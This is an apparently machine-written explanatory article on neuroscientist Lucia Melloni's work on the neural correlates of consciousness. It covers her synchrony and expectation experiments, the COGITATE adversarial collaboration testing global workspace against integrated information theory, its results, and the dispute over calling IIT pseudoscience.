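# Lucia Melloni on testing theories of consciousness and what the tests imply for AI

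## Melloni's early research on how the brain produces conscious perception

Lucia Melloni is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies what happens in the brain when a person becomes aware of something. She is best known for co-leading COGITATE, a project in which supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on experiments that could count against either theory. She wanted such a project because two of her earlier experiments, published in 2007 and 2011, led her to doubt her field's standard method.

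Melloni received her doctorate in psychology in 2006 from the Catholic University in Santiago, Chile. Her vita on the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' page *Prof. Lucia Melloni, PhD* lists both the university and the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt for that degree. She stayed in Frankfurt as a postdoctoral researcher at Goethe University, then led a group at the brain research institute and later worked at Columbia University, according to *An introduction to 2024 Keynote Speaker Lucia Melloni* (2024), an interview by the Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM). In 2017 she became a group leader at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, also in Frankfurt, and she has been a research professor of neurology at New York University. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation where she is a fellow, lists her current department as Predictive Brain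 at Ruhr University Bochum on its page *Lucia Melloni*.

In this field, consciousness means subjective experience, or what it is like to see a colour, feel a pain or think a thought. In the OHBM interview, Melloni contrasts a multicolour television that is switched on with last night's dreamless sleep. The brain and the body are the same in both cases, so something about the brain's activity must differ.

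In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed a way to look for that difference without first solving the philosophical problem of why matter gives rise to experience. They suggested that researchers search for the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), the minimal set of neural events jointly sufficient for a given experience. "Sufficient" means that producing just those events in an otherwise working brain would give the person the experience. "Minimal" means that the set excludes events that merely accompany the experience.

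Researchers usually search for the NCC with the contrastive method. An experimenter shows the same picture or word many times under conditions where people sometimes see it and sometimes miss it, sorts the trials by what people report, and subtracts the brain activity in missed trials from the activity in seen trials. The remaining activity should be the NCC.

### Two theories, and a face in a crowd

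By the time Melloni was working, several theories predicted what would be left over. Two of them matter most for her later career.

Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) began as a psychological model by Bernard Baars, and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed it into a theory of how the brain works. Suppose a friend's face appears in a crowd. Visual areas at the back of the brain detect edges and features, and a region called the fusiform face area responds to the face. According to GNWT, all of this can happen without conscious experience. If the signal is strong enough and the person is paying attention, the activity crosses a threshold and is suddenly amplified across the brain, which proponents call ignition. A network centered on the prefrontal cortex (the front of the frontal lobes) then broadcasts information about the face to the systems for memory, speech and planning, so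 the person can say the friend's name or decide to wave. In GNWT, being conscious of the face is the same thing as this information being generally available to those systems.

Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory (IIT), started from features of experience and worked out what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. The friend's face appears as one whole, with the eyes above the mouth, at a particular spot in view. According to the theory, its physical basis must therefore also be one whole, made of parts that affect each other in specific ways. The measure of this integration is a quantity called phi. To calculate it, one works out how much a set of neurons in its current state constrains its own past and future states, then divides the set in two at the place where it loses the least causal power. Phi is the amount lost. If phi is zero, the set is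 really two separate things and has no experience as a whole. Among overlapping sets, the one with the most phi is conscious, and the structure of causal relations inside it is the experience. IIT's proponents expect to find that set mainly in the back of the cortex, where densely interconnected neurons map visual space. In their view, naming the friend and waving come later and are not part of seeing the face.

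Melloni's early research was on neural synchrony. GNWT and IIT both predict synchrony between distant groups of neurons when someone sees a face, but they disagree about which groups. According to *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, the plan for COGITATE, GNWT predicts synchrony between the fusiform face area and the prefrontal cortex, while IIT predicts it between the fusiform face area and the earliest visual areas.

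### Seen and unseen words

Large groups of neurons tend to become more and less excitable in rhythm. According to the influential "40 Hz hypothesis" of the 1990s, the brain binds scattered activity into a single experience by synchronizing fast rhythms in the gamma range (roughly 30 to 100 cycles per second). Part of the evidence came from experiments, described in the review *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, in which cats were shown two incompatible images. Gamma synchrony in a cat's visual cortex indicated which image it was perceiving. But earlier studies had mostly looked at small patches of brain, or had not separated strong rhythms in one place from rhythms coordinated between places.

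In *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007) set out to separate the two. Fifteen Spanish speakers saw a word for 33 milliseconds, with a meaningless pattern before and after it, and about half a second later saw a second word. They had to say whether the two words were the same. The experimenters made the first word visible or invisible by changing the brightness of the patterns. People were right 94.5% of the time when the first word was visible and 52.2% of the time, about chance, when it was invisible.

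The brain still processed the invisible words. In a separate test, 20 people classified a word 15 milliseconds faster when it followed an invisible word with a related meaning.

During the main task 64 electrodes on the scalp recorded electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The strength of gamma rhythms at each electrode served as the measure of local processing. For coordination, the team compared every pair of electrodes, 2,016 pairs in all, using the phase-locking value:

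PLV = | (1/N) Σ exp(iΔφₙ) |

Here N is the number of trials and Δφₙ is the gap, on trial n, between the positions of the two rhythms in their cycles. The value is 1 if the gap is the same on every trial and near 0 if the gap is random. The two rhythms can peak at different times, as long as the lag between them is constant across trials.

Between 80 and 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, synchrony at 50 to 57 cycles per second was higher for visible words (p = 0.044), with links between occipital, parietal and frontal electrodes. Local gamma strength did not differ detectably (p = 0.448). Other differences followed: a positive wave over the front and centre of the head peaking at 240 milliseconds, stronger slow rhythms while people held the word in memory, and a burst of gamma around the arrival of the second word. Melloni and colleagues proposed that the brief early synchrony brought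 the word into consciousness and triggered the later differences.

The statistical evidence is weaker than that proposal needs. The team first searched the whole recording for periods in which the two conditions differed, then ran its main test on those periods, so a p-value just under 0.05 is weaker support than it looks. With 15 people, failing to find a difference in local gamma also doesn't establish that there was none. The team dealt carefully with two other concerns. They repeated the analysis with the brightness of the patterns subtracted out, and the early effect remained. They also argued that the synchrony could not be one electrical source spreading through the skull to several electrodes, because such spread has no time lag and fades with distance, whereas their effect had lags and was more common between distant electrodes.

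The result did not fit the theories neatly. Long-distance coordination involving frontal electrodes resembles what GNWT describes, and the paper suggests that synchrony might trigger ignition. But the effect was over within about 100 milliseconds, and Melloni and her colleagues noted that workspace models predict something more sustained. They also left open whether the synchrony was itself the correlate of experience or only the first step towards it. Melloni later decided that synchrony could not be the whole mechanism because, as she told OHBM, neurons in epilepsy synchronise far more than usual and the patient loses consciousness.

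### What expectation does to the timing

Some laboratories found that brain activity for seen and unseen stimuli began to differ at around 100 milliseconds, while others found no difference before 300. Melloni's next experiment tested whether the timing depends on what people already know.

Melloni, Schwiedrzik and colleagues (2011), in *Expectations Change the Signatures and Timing of Electrophysiological Correlates of Perceptual Awareness*, varied the strength of the stimulus and the viewer's expectations together. The Max Planck Society's press release *Expectations speed up conscious perception* describes the procedure. People viewed a series of images in which a symbol hidden among random dots became clearly visible, and then viewed the series in reverse. After each image they pressed a button to say whether they could see the symbol. During the reversed series they knew what to look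 for, and they still saw the symbol in images as noisy as ones in which they had earlier missed it.

EEG over the back of the head showed the same shift. Activity for seen and unseen images began to differ at about 300 milliseconds without expectations and at about 200 with them. Melloni and Schwiedrzik (2011), in *Bewusste Wahrnehmung als dynamischer und plastischer Prozess* ("Conscious perception as a dynamic and plastic process"), concluded that the timing of the processes behind awareness varies relative to the stimulus, depending on how quickly incoming information and existing knowledge converge.

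People who know a letter is there may become readier to press "yes" without seeing any better, which could explain some of the change in the reports. This bias less easily explains why the brain's responses to seen and unseen images separate a tenth of a second earlier. If the moment of separation shifts, a laboratory cannot use timing to determine which signal is the NCC.

### Before, during and after

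A year later, *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* (Aru, Bachmann and colleagues, 2012), a review on which Melloni was the senior author, argued more generally that the contrastive method cannot isolate the neural correlates of consciousness (NCC). Subtracting brain activity on missed trials from activity on seen trials leaves the NCC, but also two kinds of process that reliably accompany it.

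Some processes that differ between seen and missed trials come before the experience. Whether a person notices a faint flash depends partly on the state of the brain just before it, for example on where a slow background rhythm is in its cycle. That state cannot be the experience of the flash, because the flash has not happened yet. The review calls such processes prerequisites, and Melloni's later work calls them precursors. Attention is the typical example.

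Other brain activity follows conscious perception, as people remember, think about and report what they saw. This activity is absent when they saw nothing.

The clearest example in the review concerns single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that is essential for forming memories. In patients with electrodes there, some neurons fire when the patient reports recognising a picture and do not fire when the patient doesn't recognise it. The match is so close that an experimenter can tell from the firing alone whether the patient saw the picture. But people whose medial temporal lobes have been removed can still see. They have experiences from moment to moment and fail to store them. So the firing closely tracks awareness without being its basis, and it reflects the formation of a memory of what the person has just seen.

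Aru and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Melloni's own results. They listed her 2007 study among those that had found early signals, and warned that some of these signals might be precursors. The 2011 data supported this concern. A signal at about 100 milliseconds separated seen from unseen symbols when people had no expectations, but not when they had them, although people saw the symbol about equally often in both cases. (The 2011 summary by Melloni and Schwiedrzik puts the first difference without expectations at 300 milliseconds and does not mention this earlier one.) A late wave called the P300, which many researchers took as the mark of conscious access, appeared only when people had to load the symbol into memory for the first time. A component at about 200 milliseconds remained regardless of expectations or memory demands. On this view, the 2007 study also mixes awareness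 with success at the task, because people who saw the first word could do the task and people who missed it were guessing.

As a remedy, the review proposes bringing the same stimulus into awareness by different routes, such as attention in one condition and expectation in another, and keeping only the activity that the routes share. To find the consequences of awareness, researchers can disrupt a signal and check whether experience survives. Neither test is decisive. A precursor common to every route would pass the first test, and the review acknowledges that the search gets harder if the NCC occurs at different times depending on the route.

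Much of this was relevant to GNWT, because most of the evidence for the prefrontal cortex's role came from contrasts between seen and unseen trials. The review cites an experiment in which people did not have to report what they saw, and the difference between visible and invisible stimuli appeared in visual areas but not in the prefrontal cortex. Other evidence did support a prefrontal role. Patients with prefrontal damage need a stronger stimulus before they report seeing it. When Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham compared conditions in which people performed equally well but differed in what they said they saw, the only brain region that differed was prefrontal.

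### What held up

Later research has generally supported the 2012 argument and the signal at 200 milliseconds. Railo, Revonsuo and Koivisto (2015), in *Behavioral and electrophysiological evidence for fast emergence of visual consciousness*, found that people can report whether they saw something in just over 200 milliseconds, before the late activity in frontal and parietal areas begins. Filimonov, Koivisto and Revonsuo (2026), in *New evidence and challenges in ERP and MEG correlates of consciousness*, reviewed 53 studies published since 2020 and found an early negative wave over the back of the head, starting between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in 49 of them. The late positive wave, in the same family as the P300, often disappeared when the stimulus was irrelevant to the task, even though people saw it.

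This does not show that the early wave is the NCC. Some studies in the review found that the wave depends on attention, which would make at least part of it a precursor, and only seven of the 53 studies did not ask participants to report what they perceived. The 2007 claim that a burst of long-distance gamma synchrony leads to awareness has held up less well, since Melloni herself no longer thinks synchrony is enough.

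A recent extension of GNWT, the "global playground", also accommodates the new results. In this version, the late wave is not always necessary for consciousness. Activity at around the same time is still required, and the frontal cortex still has a crucial role, but the activity can take a form that the usual EEG analysis might miss. The extension may be right, but it also shows that a single result can do little to weaken a theory when its supporters decide afterwards what it predicted.

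In *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness*, Lepauvre and Melloni (2021) argued that initial findings had inspired theories even though researchers could not properly interpret those findings using the contrastive method. Some theories were built on early signals in sensory areas and others on late signals further forward in the brain, and supporters of each then looked for results that confirmed their own. Better controls would help, but they would not by themselves make anyone give up a theory. For that, they argued, researchers had to test contradictory predictions of different theories within the same experiment.

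## The case for adversarial collaboration and the design of COGITATE

Such tests were rare, and Melloni had helped to count them. In *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories*, Yaron, Melloni and colleagues (2022) surveyed nearly two decades of experiments and recorded which theory each one was said to support. Her co-authors included Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University and Michael Pitts of Reed College, who lead COGITATE with her.

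The team searched an index of scientific papers for work that named one of four theories as its topic or cited one of twelve key papers about them. The four were GNWT, IIT, recurrent processing theory, which locates consciousness in feedback loops within sensory areas, and higher-order theory, which holds that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain forms a further representation of it. After discarding reviews, purely behavioural studies and papers that were not about consciousness, they had 365 papers reporting 412 experiments. For each experiment they coded the methods, the findings and the theory that the original researchers thought the findings favoured, without judging whether those researchers were right.

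Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory. Thirty-five percent were designed to test a theory's predictions, while 41% brought in a theory afterwards to interpret the results. Just 7% tested predictions of more than one theory. Experiments designed as tests were more likely to challenge a theory, which suggests that challenges were rare partly because most experiments were not designed as tests.

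Yaron and colleagues then trained a program to predict which theories an experiment supported from its methods alone. It was right 80% of the time, whereas predictions based only on how often each theory was supported would have been right 68% of the time. The most useful predictor was whether the experiment compared whole states, such as waking and anaesthesia, or particular contents, such as seeing and missing a word. Of the experiments that supported IIT, 79% compared states, and of those that supported GNWT, 73% studied contents. When the team analysed state and content experiments separately, using only the experimental procedure or only the recording technique, most of the program's advantage disappeared.

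Mudrik read the survey as evidence of "a built-in confirmation bias", according to Medical Xpress (2022). The psychologist Axel Cleeremans argued more cautiously in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, a commentary on the survey, that the 80% figure need not indicate pervasive bias, because the theories do not always address the same aspect of consciousness. His reading of that figure seems right, since a group studying anaesthesia and a group studying briefly flashed words will use different methods even if everyone is scrupulous.

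The timing data are harder to explain away. Among experiments designed to test a theory, those supporting GNWT placed the neural correlate of consciousness at about 340 milliseconds after the stimulus on average, and those supporting recurrent processing theory placed it at about 228, each consistent with the theory under test. In the full set of experiments, the gap was much smaller, at 290 against 246. Differences between tasks could still explain some of this, and journals' reluctance to publish null results could explain some of the missing challenges to the theories. The survey shows that a theory could collect support for years without ever being tested against a rival on the same data, though it can't show that any particular researcher distorted the evidence.

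### Getting rivals to agree on a test

Melloni, Mudrik, Pitts and Christof Koch, who was by then a proponent of IIT, proposed adversarial collaboration as a remedy in *Making the hard problem of consciousness easier* (2021). In a passage that Bownds (2021) quotes, they propose finding the points where two theories diverge most tellingly, getting agreement on exactly what each theory predicts there, and designing experiments to test those predictions.

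Melloni's plan, as Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times*, was to have two rival groups design an experiment together and see how well each theory predicted what happens in the brain during a conscious experience. A theorist who has agreed to a prediction before the results are in can't easily reinterpret the theory to fit them. And because both theories are tested on the same people, pictures and recordings, neither side can choose the methods that usually favour it.

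The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's framework for adversarial collaboration inspired COGITATE, according to McGill University's *Landmark collaboration probes the foundations of consciousness*. Kahneman argued that others can learn something even if the adversaries don't change their minds. This is a sensible expectation because Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi had each spent many years developing a theory, and a project that depended on one of them giving up would probably have failed. Others, such as students choosing what to work on, have much less to lose by following the evidence.

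According to the project's website, ARC-COGITATE, planning began in March 2018 at a small meeting in Seattle hosted by the Allen Institute, a brain research centre. Dehaene represented GNWT, and Tononi, Koch and the neurologist Melanie Boly represented IIT. Over the following months, Melloni, Mudrik and Pitts worked with the theorists to settle the experiments, recording methods, sample sizes and rules for excluding participants. They preregistered all of this by depositing a dated record of the plan before collecting the data. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the project.

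### Who touched the data, and when

Under the plan, laboratories with no commitment to either theory would collect and analyse the data, with at least two laboratories for each recording method. In practice the separation was slightly incomplete. ARC-COGITATE lists Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as a principal investigator at the University of Wisconsin, one of the sites that recorded from patients. Other people collected and analysed those recordings, so the effect was probably small.

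A subtler danger came from the analysis. Anyone working with brain recordings faces dozens of defensible choices, such as which statistical method to use or where to draw the border of a brain region. Trying many combinations and keeping the most attractive one is a reliable way to find effects that aren't there. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the paper that reports the first experiment, describe how the consortium dealt with this. For two of the three recording methods, analysts made their choices using a third of the data, added the chosen analyses to the preregistration, and then ran them on the other two thirds. (The original plan was to split the data in half.)

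The COGITATE team did not split the recordings from electrodes inside the brain, because such recordings are rare and the electrodes sit in different places in each patient. The intracranial results are therefore less protected than the others, but they matter a lot because two of the three predictions depend on precise timing.

The consortium also wanted samples large enough that a missing effect would mean something. It aimed for about two and a half times the usual number of participants per laboratory. In the end 256 people took part:

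- 120 had functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen and shows where the brain is active to within a few millimetres, but only slowly.
- 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head and is fast but vague about location.
- 34 had intracranial recordings, from electrodes that surgeons had implanted to investigate severe epilepsy. These are both fast and precise, but cover only the spots where a patient needed an electrode.

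The intracranial group had fewer than the 50 patients planned. After exclusions and the split, the final tests included 73 people for fMRI and 65 for MEG.

### A face on the screen for a second and a half

Participants in the first experiment saw clearly visible images, one at a time. Each image showed a face, an object, a letter or a "false font" (a shape that resembles a letter but isn't one). Each category had 20 examples, seen from the front, left or right, and each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds.

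Participants pressed a button when one of two targets appeared. In some blocks the targets were a particular face and a particular object, and in others a particular letter and a particular false font. They saw faces in both kinds of block, but faces mattered to the task only in the first. The direction a face was pointing never mattered. The consortium chose this design to separate awareness from the task, which Melloni's 2007 study had not done. If a brain area's response to a face is part of the experience of seeing it, the response should persist when the person is looking for letters.

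Suppose someone looking for letters sees a face, turned to the left, for 1.5 seconds. The predictions of GNWT and IIT differ in three ways.

GNWT and IIT disagree first about where in the brain the content of an experience can be found. To test this, the researchers used decoding. They trained a program to tell from activity in one brain area what a person was looking at, then tried it on new trials. GNWT predicts that the prefrontal cortex holds information about what the person sees, such as that it is a face and that it points left. IIT predicts that decoding works best in the posterior cortex and that adding prefrontal activity does not improve it. The IIT camp did not regard this as a critical test, because their theory concerns a system's causal structure from the inside, not what an outside observer can read from it.

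The disagreement about timing is more surprising. According to IIT, the experience is identical to a causal structure in the brain, so activity specific to the face should last in the posterior cortex for as long as the person sees it, here 1.5 seconds. GNWT's proponents expect two bursts of prefrontal activity, even though the experience is continuous, because the workspace needs updating only when something changes. The prefrontal cortex should ignite about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appears, then go quiet while temporary changes in the connections between neurons preserve the information. It should ignite again when the face vanishes and leaves a blank screen.

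In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, GNWT's prediction of a second burst depends on the person consciously detecting that the image has gone, and one passage says only that ignition would "possibly" occur then. The final criteria still counted a missing second burst against the theory.

The last disagreement is about which areas synchronize with the fusiform face area, and for how long. Under GNWT, it should synchronize briefly with the prefrontal cortex, at around the time of the first ignition. Under IIT, it should synchronize with the earliest visual areas, in the gamma range, for as long as the experience lasts.

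The consortium wrote down in advance which results would count against each theory:

| Test | Against GNWT | Against IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Category or orientation cannot be decoded from the prefrontal cortex | Category or orientation cannot be decoded from the posterior cortex, or adding prefrontal activity improves decoding |
| Duration | No brief prefrontal activity at both the start and the end of the image | No content-specific posterior activity that lasts as long as the image |
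| Synchrony | No brief link between category-selective areas and the prefrontal cortex | No sustained link between category-selective areas and early visual areas |

These criteria were fairly generous. For decoding, a theory needed only one pair of categories that could be told apart and one category whose orientation could be read. For duration, one feature of the experience was enough. The consortium also weighted the tests by how central each prediction was to the theory and how well the method could test it. In the published protocol, some negative outcomes count as less conclusive because a limitation of the recordings might explain them. That is reasonable, since failing to detect synchrony does not show there is none, but it also meant that nobody could pick a winner just by counting passes and failures.

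### Is this a test of consciousness at all?

Participants in this experiment saw everything they were shown, so the researchers could not use the contrastive method. A critic can fairly object that they were studying how the brain processes images, much of which happens without any experience. In Melloni's 2007 study, for example, invisible words still sped up people's responses to related words.

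Ferrante and colleagues reply that they were trying to challenge the two theories, not to find the neural correlate of consciousness. If a theory says that some brain activity is necessary for consciously seeing a face, that activity should appear whenever someone clearly sees one. A large, high-contrast face in the centre of the screen is easy to see, so if the expected signal is missing, the theory's defenders can't blame a faint stimulus.

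This is a good reply, but it applies only to failed predictions. Suppose posterior activity lasts exactly as long as a face is on the screen. IIT would pass the duration test, but unconscious visual processing might last just as long, so the result would be poor evidence that the activity is the experience. The consortium accepted this limit and treated failed predictions as more informative than successful ones.

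The argument also depends on participants having been conscious of the right things. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test indicated that people noticed the images even when these were irrelevant to the task, and the researchers used eye tracking to check that participants kept looking at the screen. It is more of an assumption that participants experienced a face's orientation for the whole 1.5 seconds, or registered the moment it disappeared. That assumption is plausible for an isolated image with nothing competing for attention, but the prediction about the second ignition depends on it.

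### The video-game experiment

COGITATE planned another experiment to bring back the comparison between seen and unseen stimuli. It relies on inattentional blindness, people's tendency to miss something in plain view when they are busy with something else.

Participants play a game in which they steer a coloured orb to collect falling disks of the same colour and avoid the others. Every few seconds a face or an object appears on one of four squares in the background, at full contrast for a quarter of a second before fading. Sometimes the game then pauses, an arrow points to where the image was, and the player says whether anything was there. The question comes straight away so that players have little time to forget what they saw. The game gets harder or easier depending on how well they play, which keeps them occupied.

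In another condition, participants watch a replay of the game, ignore the disks, and press a button for faces in some runs and for objects in others. The researchers can then check whether a signal that distinguishes seen from unseen images during the game also appears when participants see the same images during a different task.

GNWT predicts that brain activity on seen and unseen trials will be much the same for the first 250 milliseconds. After that, only a seen image should ignite the prefrontal cortex and be decodable there. IIT predicts that the relevant differences will be in the posterior cortex. Each theory predicts that the same areas will synchronise as in the first experiment, but only when the person sees the image.

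The experiment also tests why people miss things. According to GNWT, people may miss an image because the workspace is already occupied, so higher prefrontal activity just before the image appears should make a miss more likely. According to IIT, seeing depends on the state of the posterior cortex, so greater excitability or synchrony there beforehand should make seeing more likely. The first experiment could not test this because nobody missed anything.

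The consortium preregistered the fMRI and MEG parts of the video game experiment separately, but the full comparison of the theories had not appeared by the summer of 2026. At the end of July, ARC-COGITATE's *Publications* page listed the first experiment's results and datasets but no results paper for the video game.

*Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, a conference poster by Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026), reports some early findings. Seen images produced an early negative wave at about 220 to 270 milliseconds, followed from about 320 to 550 milliseconds by a negative wave over the front and centre of the head and a positive one over the back. A later wave in the P300 family appeared only after the game had paused and people had to report. The team then trained a classifier on the trials with reports and used it to sort the remaining two thirds into likely seen and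 likely unseen. Those trials still showed the first two stages but not the late wave. Pitts and colleagues suggest that awareness may need a second stage of processing after the early wave.

The absence of the late wave fits other evidence that this wave reflects reporting more than seeing. The case for a second stage is weaker. A classifier that learned to recognise seen trials by their brain activity will tend to pick out trials with similar activity, so finding the same waves again is partly a result of the method. The timing of the second stage roughly matches the ignition GNWT predicts, but a wave over the front of the scalp need not come from the prefrontal cortex. Neither side can count it as evidence for its theory until the fMRI and MEG analyses show where it originates.

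## The COGITATE results and the dispute over IIT as pseudoscience

COGITATE's leaders presented the results of the first experiment on 23 June 2023 in a New York theatre, before the work had passed peer review. The event was part of the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness and included a rock band and a rap about consciousness. A screen showed results that matched a theory's predictions in green and results that contradicted them in red. IIT had more green than GNWT, and the audience responded as though IIT had won, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023).

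The project leaders insisted that nobody had won. Activity at the back of the brain had lasted as long as the images, as IIT predicted, but the sustained synchrony it also predicted was missing. The prefrontal cortex had responded when an image appeared, as GNWT predicted, but not when the image vanished. Melanie Boly still told the audience that the results supported IIT's claim that posterior areas are sufficient for consciousness. But the participants' prefrontal cortex had also responded to the images, so the experiment could not establish what the posterior cortex does on its own.

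Stanislas Dehaene did not admit defeat either. Daniel Kahneman had warned the project leaders that when adversaries face an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to accommodate it. Dehaene joked on stage that he had decided to follow Kahneman's advice.

That evening Christof Koch settled a bet he had lost to the philosopher David Chalmers, though he did not concede IIT. In 1998 Koch had wagered a case of wine that researchers would find the neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years. Science's *'Adversarial' search for neural basis of consciousness yields first results* (2023) quoted him as saying he had lost the battle "but won the war for science".

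### The open letter

Megan Peters, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine, was in the audience and disliked the horse-race presentation. She disliked the news coverage more. As the journalist Per Snaprud recounts in *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers*, most reports mentioned only two of dozens of theories, and some called IIT "leading", "dominant" or "well-established". Peters thought IIT was bound to do well because the experiment had never seriously challenged its central components.

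Her former mentor Hakwan Lau began drafting a protest. *Nature* had already asked him to review the study's manuscript, and his review was negative. Zimmer reported that Lau thought the team had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau has developed his own theory of consciousness, so he was not neutral, but that doesn't affect whether the newspapers had oversold IIT.

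The letter, *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness as Pseudoscience*, appeared online in mid-September 2023 with 124 signatures and caused an uproar, as Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported. The signatories included Lau, Peters and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They argued in a few paragraphs that COGITATE had not tested the fundamental parts of IIT, and objected that under IIT even plants might be slightly conscious. They said they had "a duty to protect the public from scientific misinformation".

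Chalmers, who does not support IIT, wrote that using the word "pseudoscience" was like "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". The neuroscientist Erik Hoel noted in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that the letter had about ten times as many signatories as citations. Liad Mudrik told Snaprud about a doctoral examination at her university a few weeks after the letter. The examiner, a neurobiologist from outside the field, began by asking why they were talking about consciousness when they had just heard that it was pseudoscience.

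Melloni seems to have made no published comment on the letter. She told Zimmer that the collaboration pleased her because the rivals were trying to resolve their disagreements "instead of just doing this parallel play".

### Is IIT testable?

The critics set out their case more fully in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. By then the group had voted to keep the word "pseudoscience", which the paper defines as presenting unscientific claims, such as ones that nobody could test even in principle, as if they were science. The co-authors included Axel Cleeremans, who had written the commentary on Melloni's survey, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

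Most of their argument concerns phi. IIT's proponents say phi measures how conscious a system is, so the obvious test would be to measure it in people who are awake, asleep or anaesthetised. But an exact calculation would have to cover every part of the brain at every scale, from quantum events to whole regions and from nanoseconds to days. Klincewicz and colleagues call this impossible in principle. Researchers can calculate phi exactly only for toy systems of a few units, such as small grids of logic gates. According to IIT, some of these grids are conscious even when all the relevant gates are inactive. That consciousness would have no observable effects, so the critics compare attributing it to a grid with saying the grid has a soul.

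In experiments inspired by IIT, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and find that the response is more complex in people who are awake than in people under anaesthesia. Klincewicz and colleagues accept this as good science, but they point out that the experiments measure complexity in general rather than phi, and that many other theories predict the same difference.

They also warn that if courts, hospitals or legislators came to believe that phi is consciousness, an untested idea could influence clinical triage, abortion law, the rights of unresponsive patients, and the treatment of insects, lab-grown brain tissue and artificial intelligence.

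IIT proponents Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, writing that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". They argued that IIT begins with subjective experience and accounts for it in objective, testable terms. They saw the attack as a symptom of a crisis in computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of.

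The critics are right about what COGITATE tested, and the consortium agrees with them. Ferrante and colleagues distinguish the mathematical or computational core of each theory, which is hard to test directly, from its proposed implementation in the brain, which their experiment did test. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* calls IIT's claim about the back of the brain an "auxiliary prediction". A theorist whose predictions all failed could therefore propose a different brain area and keep phi. Dehaene made the same complaint in 2023, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), called this limitation a pity but necessary for comparing the theories at all.

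COGITATE did not test GNWT's core either, yet the critics don't call GNWT pseudoscience. Their reason is that GNWT's proponents say which brain network should carry information about what a person is conscious of, so if someone consciously saw something and that network carried no trace of it, the result would count against the theory. But IIT's proponents took a similar risk in COGITATE. They predicted sustained synchrony within the posterior cortex, which few other theories imply, and the consortium did not find it, so at least IIT's claims about the brain can fail a test.

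Phi is a harder case, though "impossible in principle" seems too strong for a calculation that is hopelessly long. Chemists can't solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for a large molecule either, but they can check their approximations against its measured properties. Nobody knows how to check whether an inactive grid of logic gates has an experience. Any theory of consciousness has this problem when applied to things that can't report what they experience. Boly's claim in New York shows that the worry about overselling had some basis, and the difficulty of checking phi is a good reason to keep it out of triage decisions, but that difficulty doesn't justify calling two decades of theoretical and experimental work pseudoscience.

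The reply from IIT's side is also weak where it blames functionalism. Whether anyone can measure phi doesn't depend on whether the critics are functionalists, though many of them may well be. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (2025), Seth and Àlex Gómez-Marín likewise thought the pseudoscience charge unwarranted and found fault with IIT's defence.

### What the recordings showed

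*Nature* published the COGITATE results on 30 April 2025. Several of the most important findings were absences. To judge whether an effect was really missing or only undetected, Ferrante and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | effect)

A value of 5 means that the data are five times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. A value near 1 is inconclusive. The team generally took values above 3 as evidence of no effect.

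The first prediction was about where the brain holds the content of an experience. The team trained a program to tell faces from objects on trials in which participants were looking for letters, then tested it on trials in which faces and objects mattered to the task. Using recordings from electrodes in the posterior cortex, the program was right more than 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Using prefrontal electrodes, it was right about 70% of the time, and only from around 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the image appeared.

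The results for orientation differed much more between brain regions. Guessing whether a face pointed left, right or forward would be correct 33% of the time. Decoding from posterior electrodes was about 95% accurate, while decoding from prefrontal electrodes was no better than guessing, with Bayes factors between 5 and 9 in favour of no effect. fMRI showed the same pattern. MEG decoding from the prefrontal cortex was 35% accurate, which was above chance, but the signal may have leaked in from areas further back. Adding prefrontal recordings to posterior ones did not improve decoding in either the intracranial or the MEG data.

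IIT passed this test, although its proponents had never regarded it as critical. GNWT passed for category, but for orientation its only support was the doubtful MEG result. Dehaene told Science that the design, which Tononi had favoured, made decoding from the front of the brain less sensitive. The consortium replied that the same recordings did reveal category there, but this answers only part of the objection, because a fine detail like orientation could be harder to detect than the difference between a face and a clock. If such details are absent from the prefrontal cortex, GNWT's proponents may have to say that it broadcasts only some of what people experience, perhaps abstract categories.

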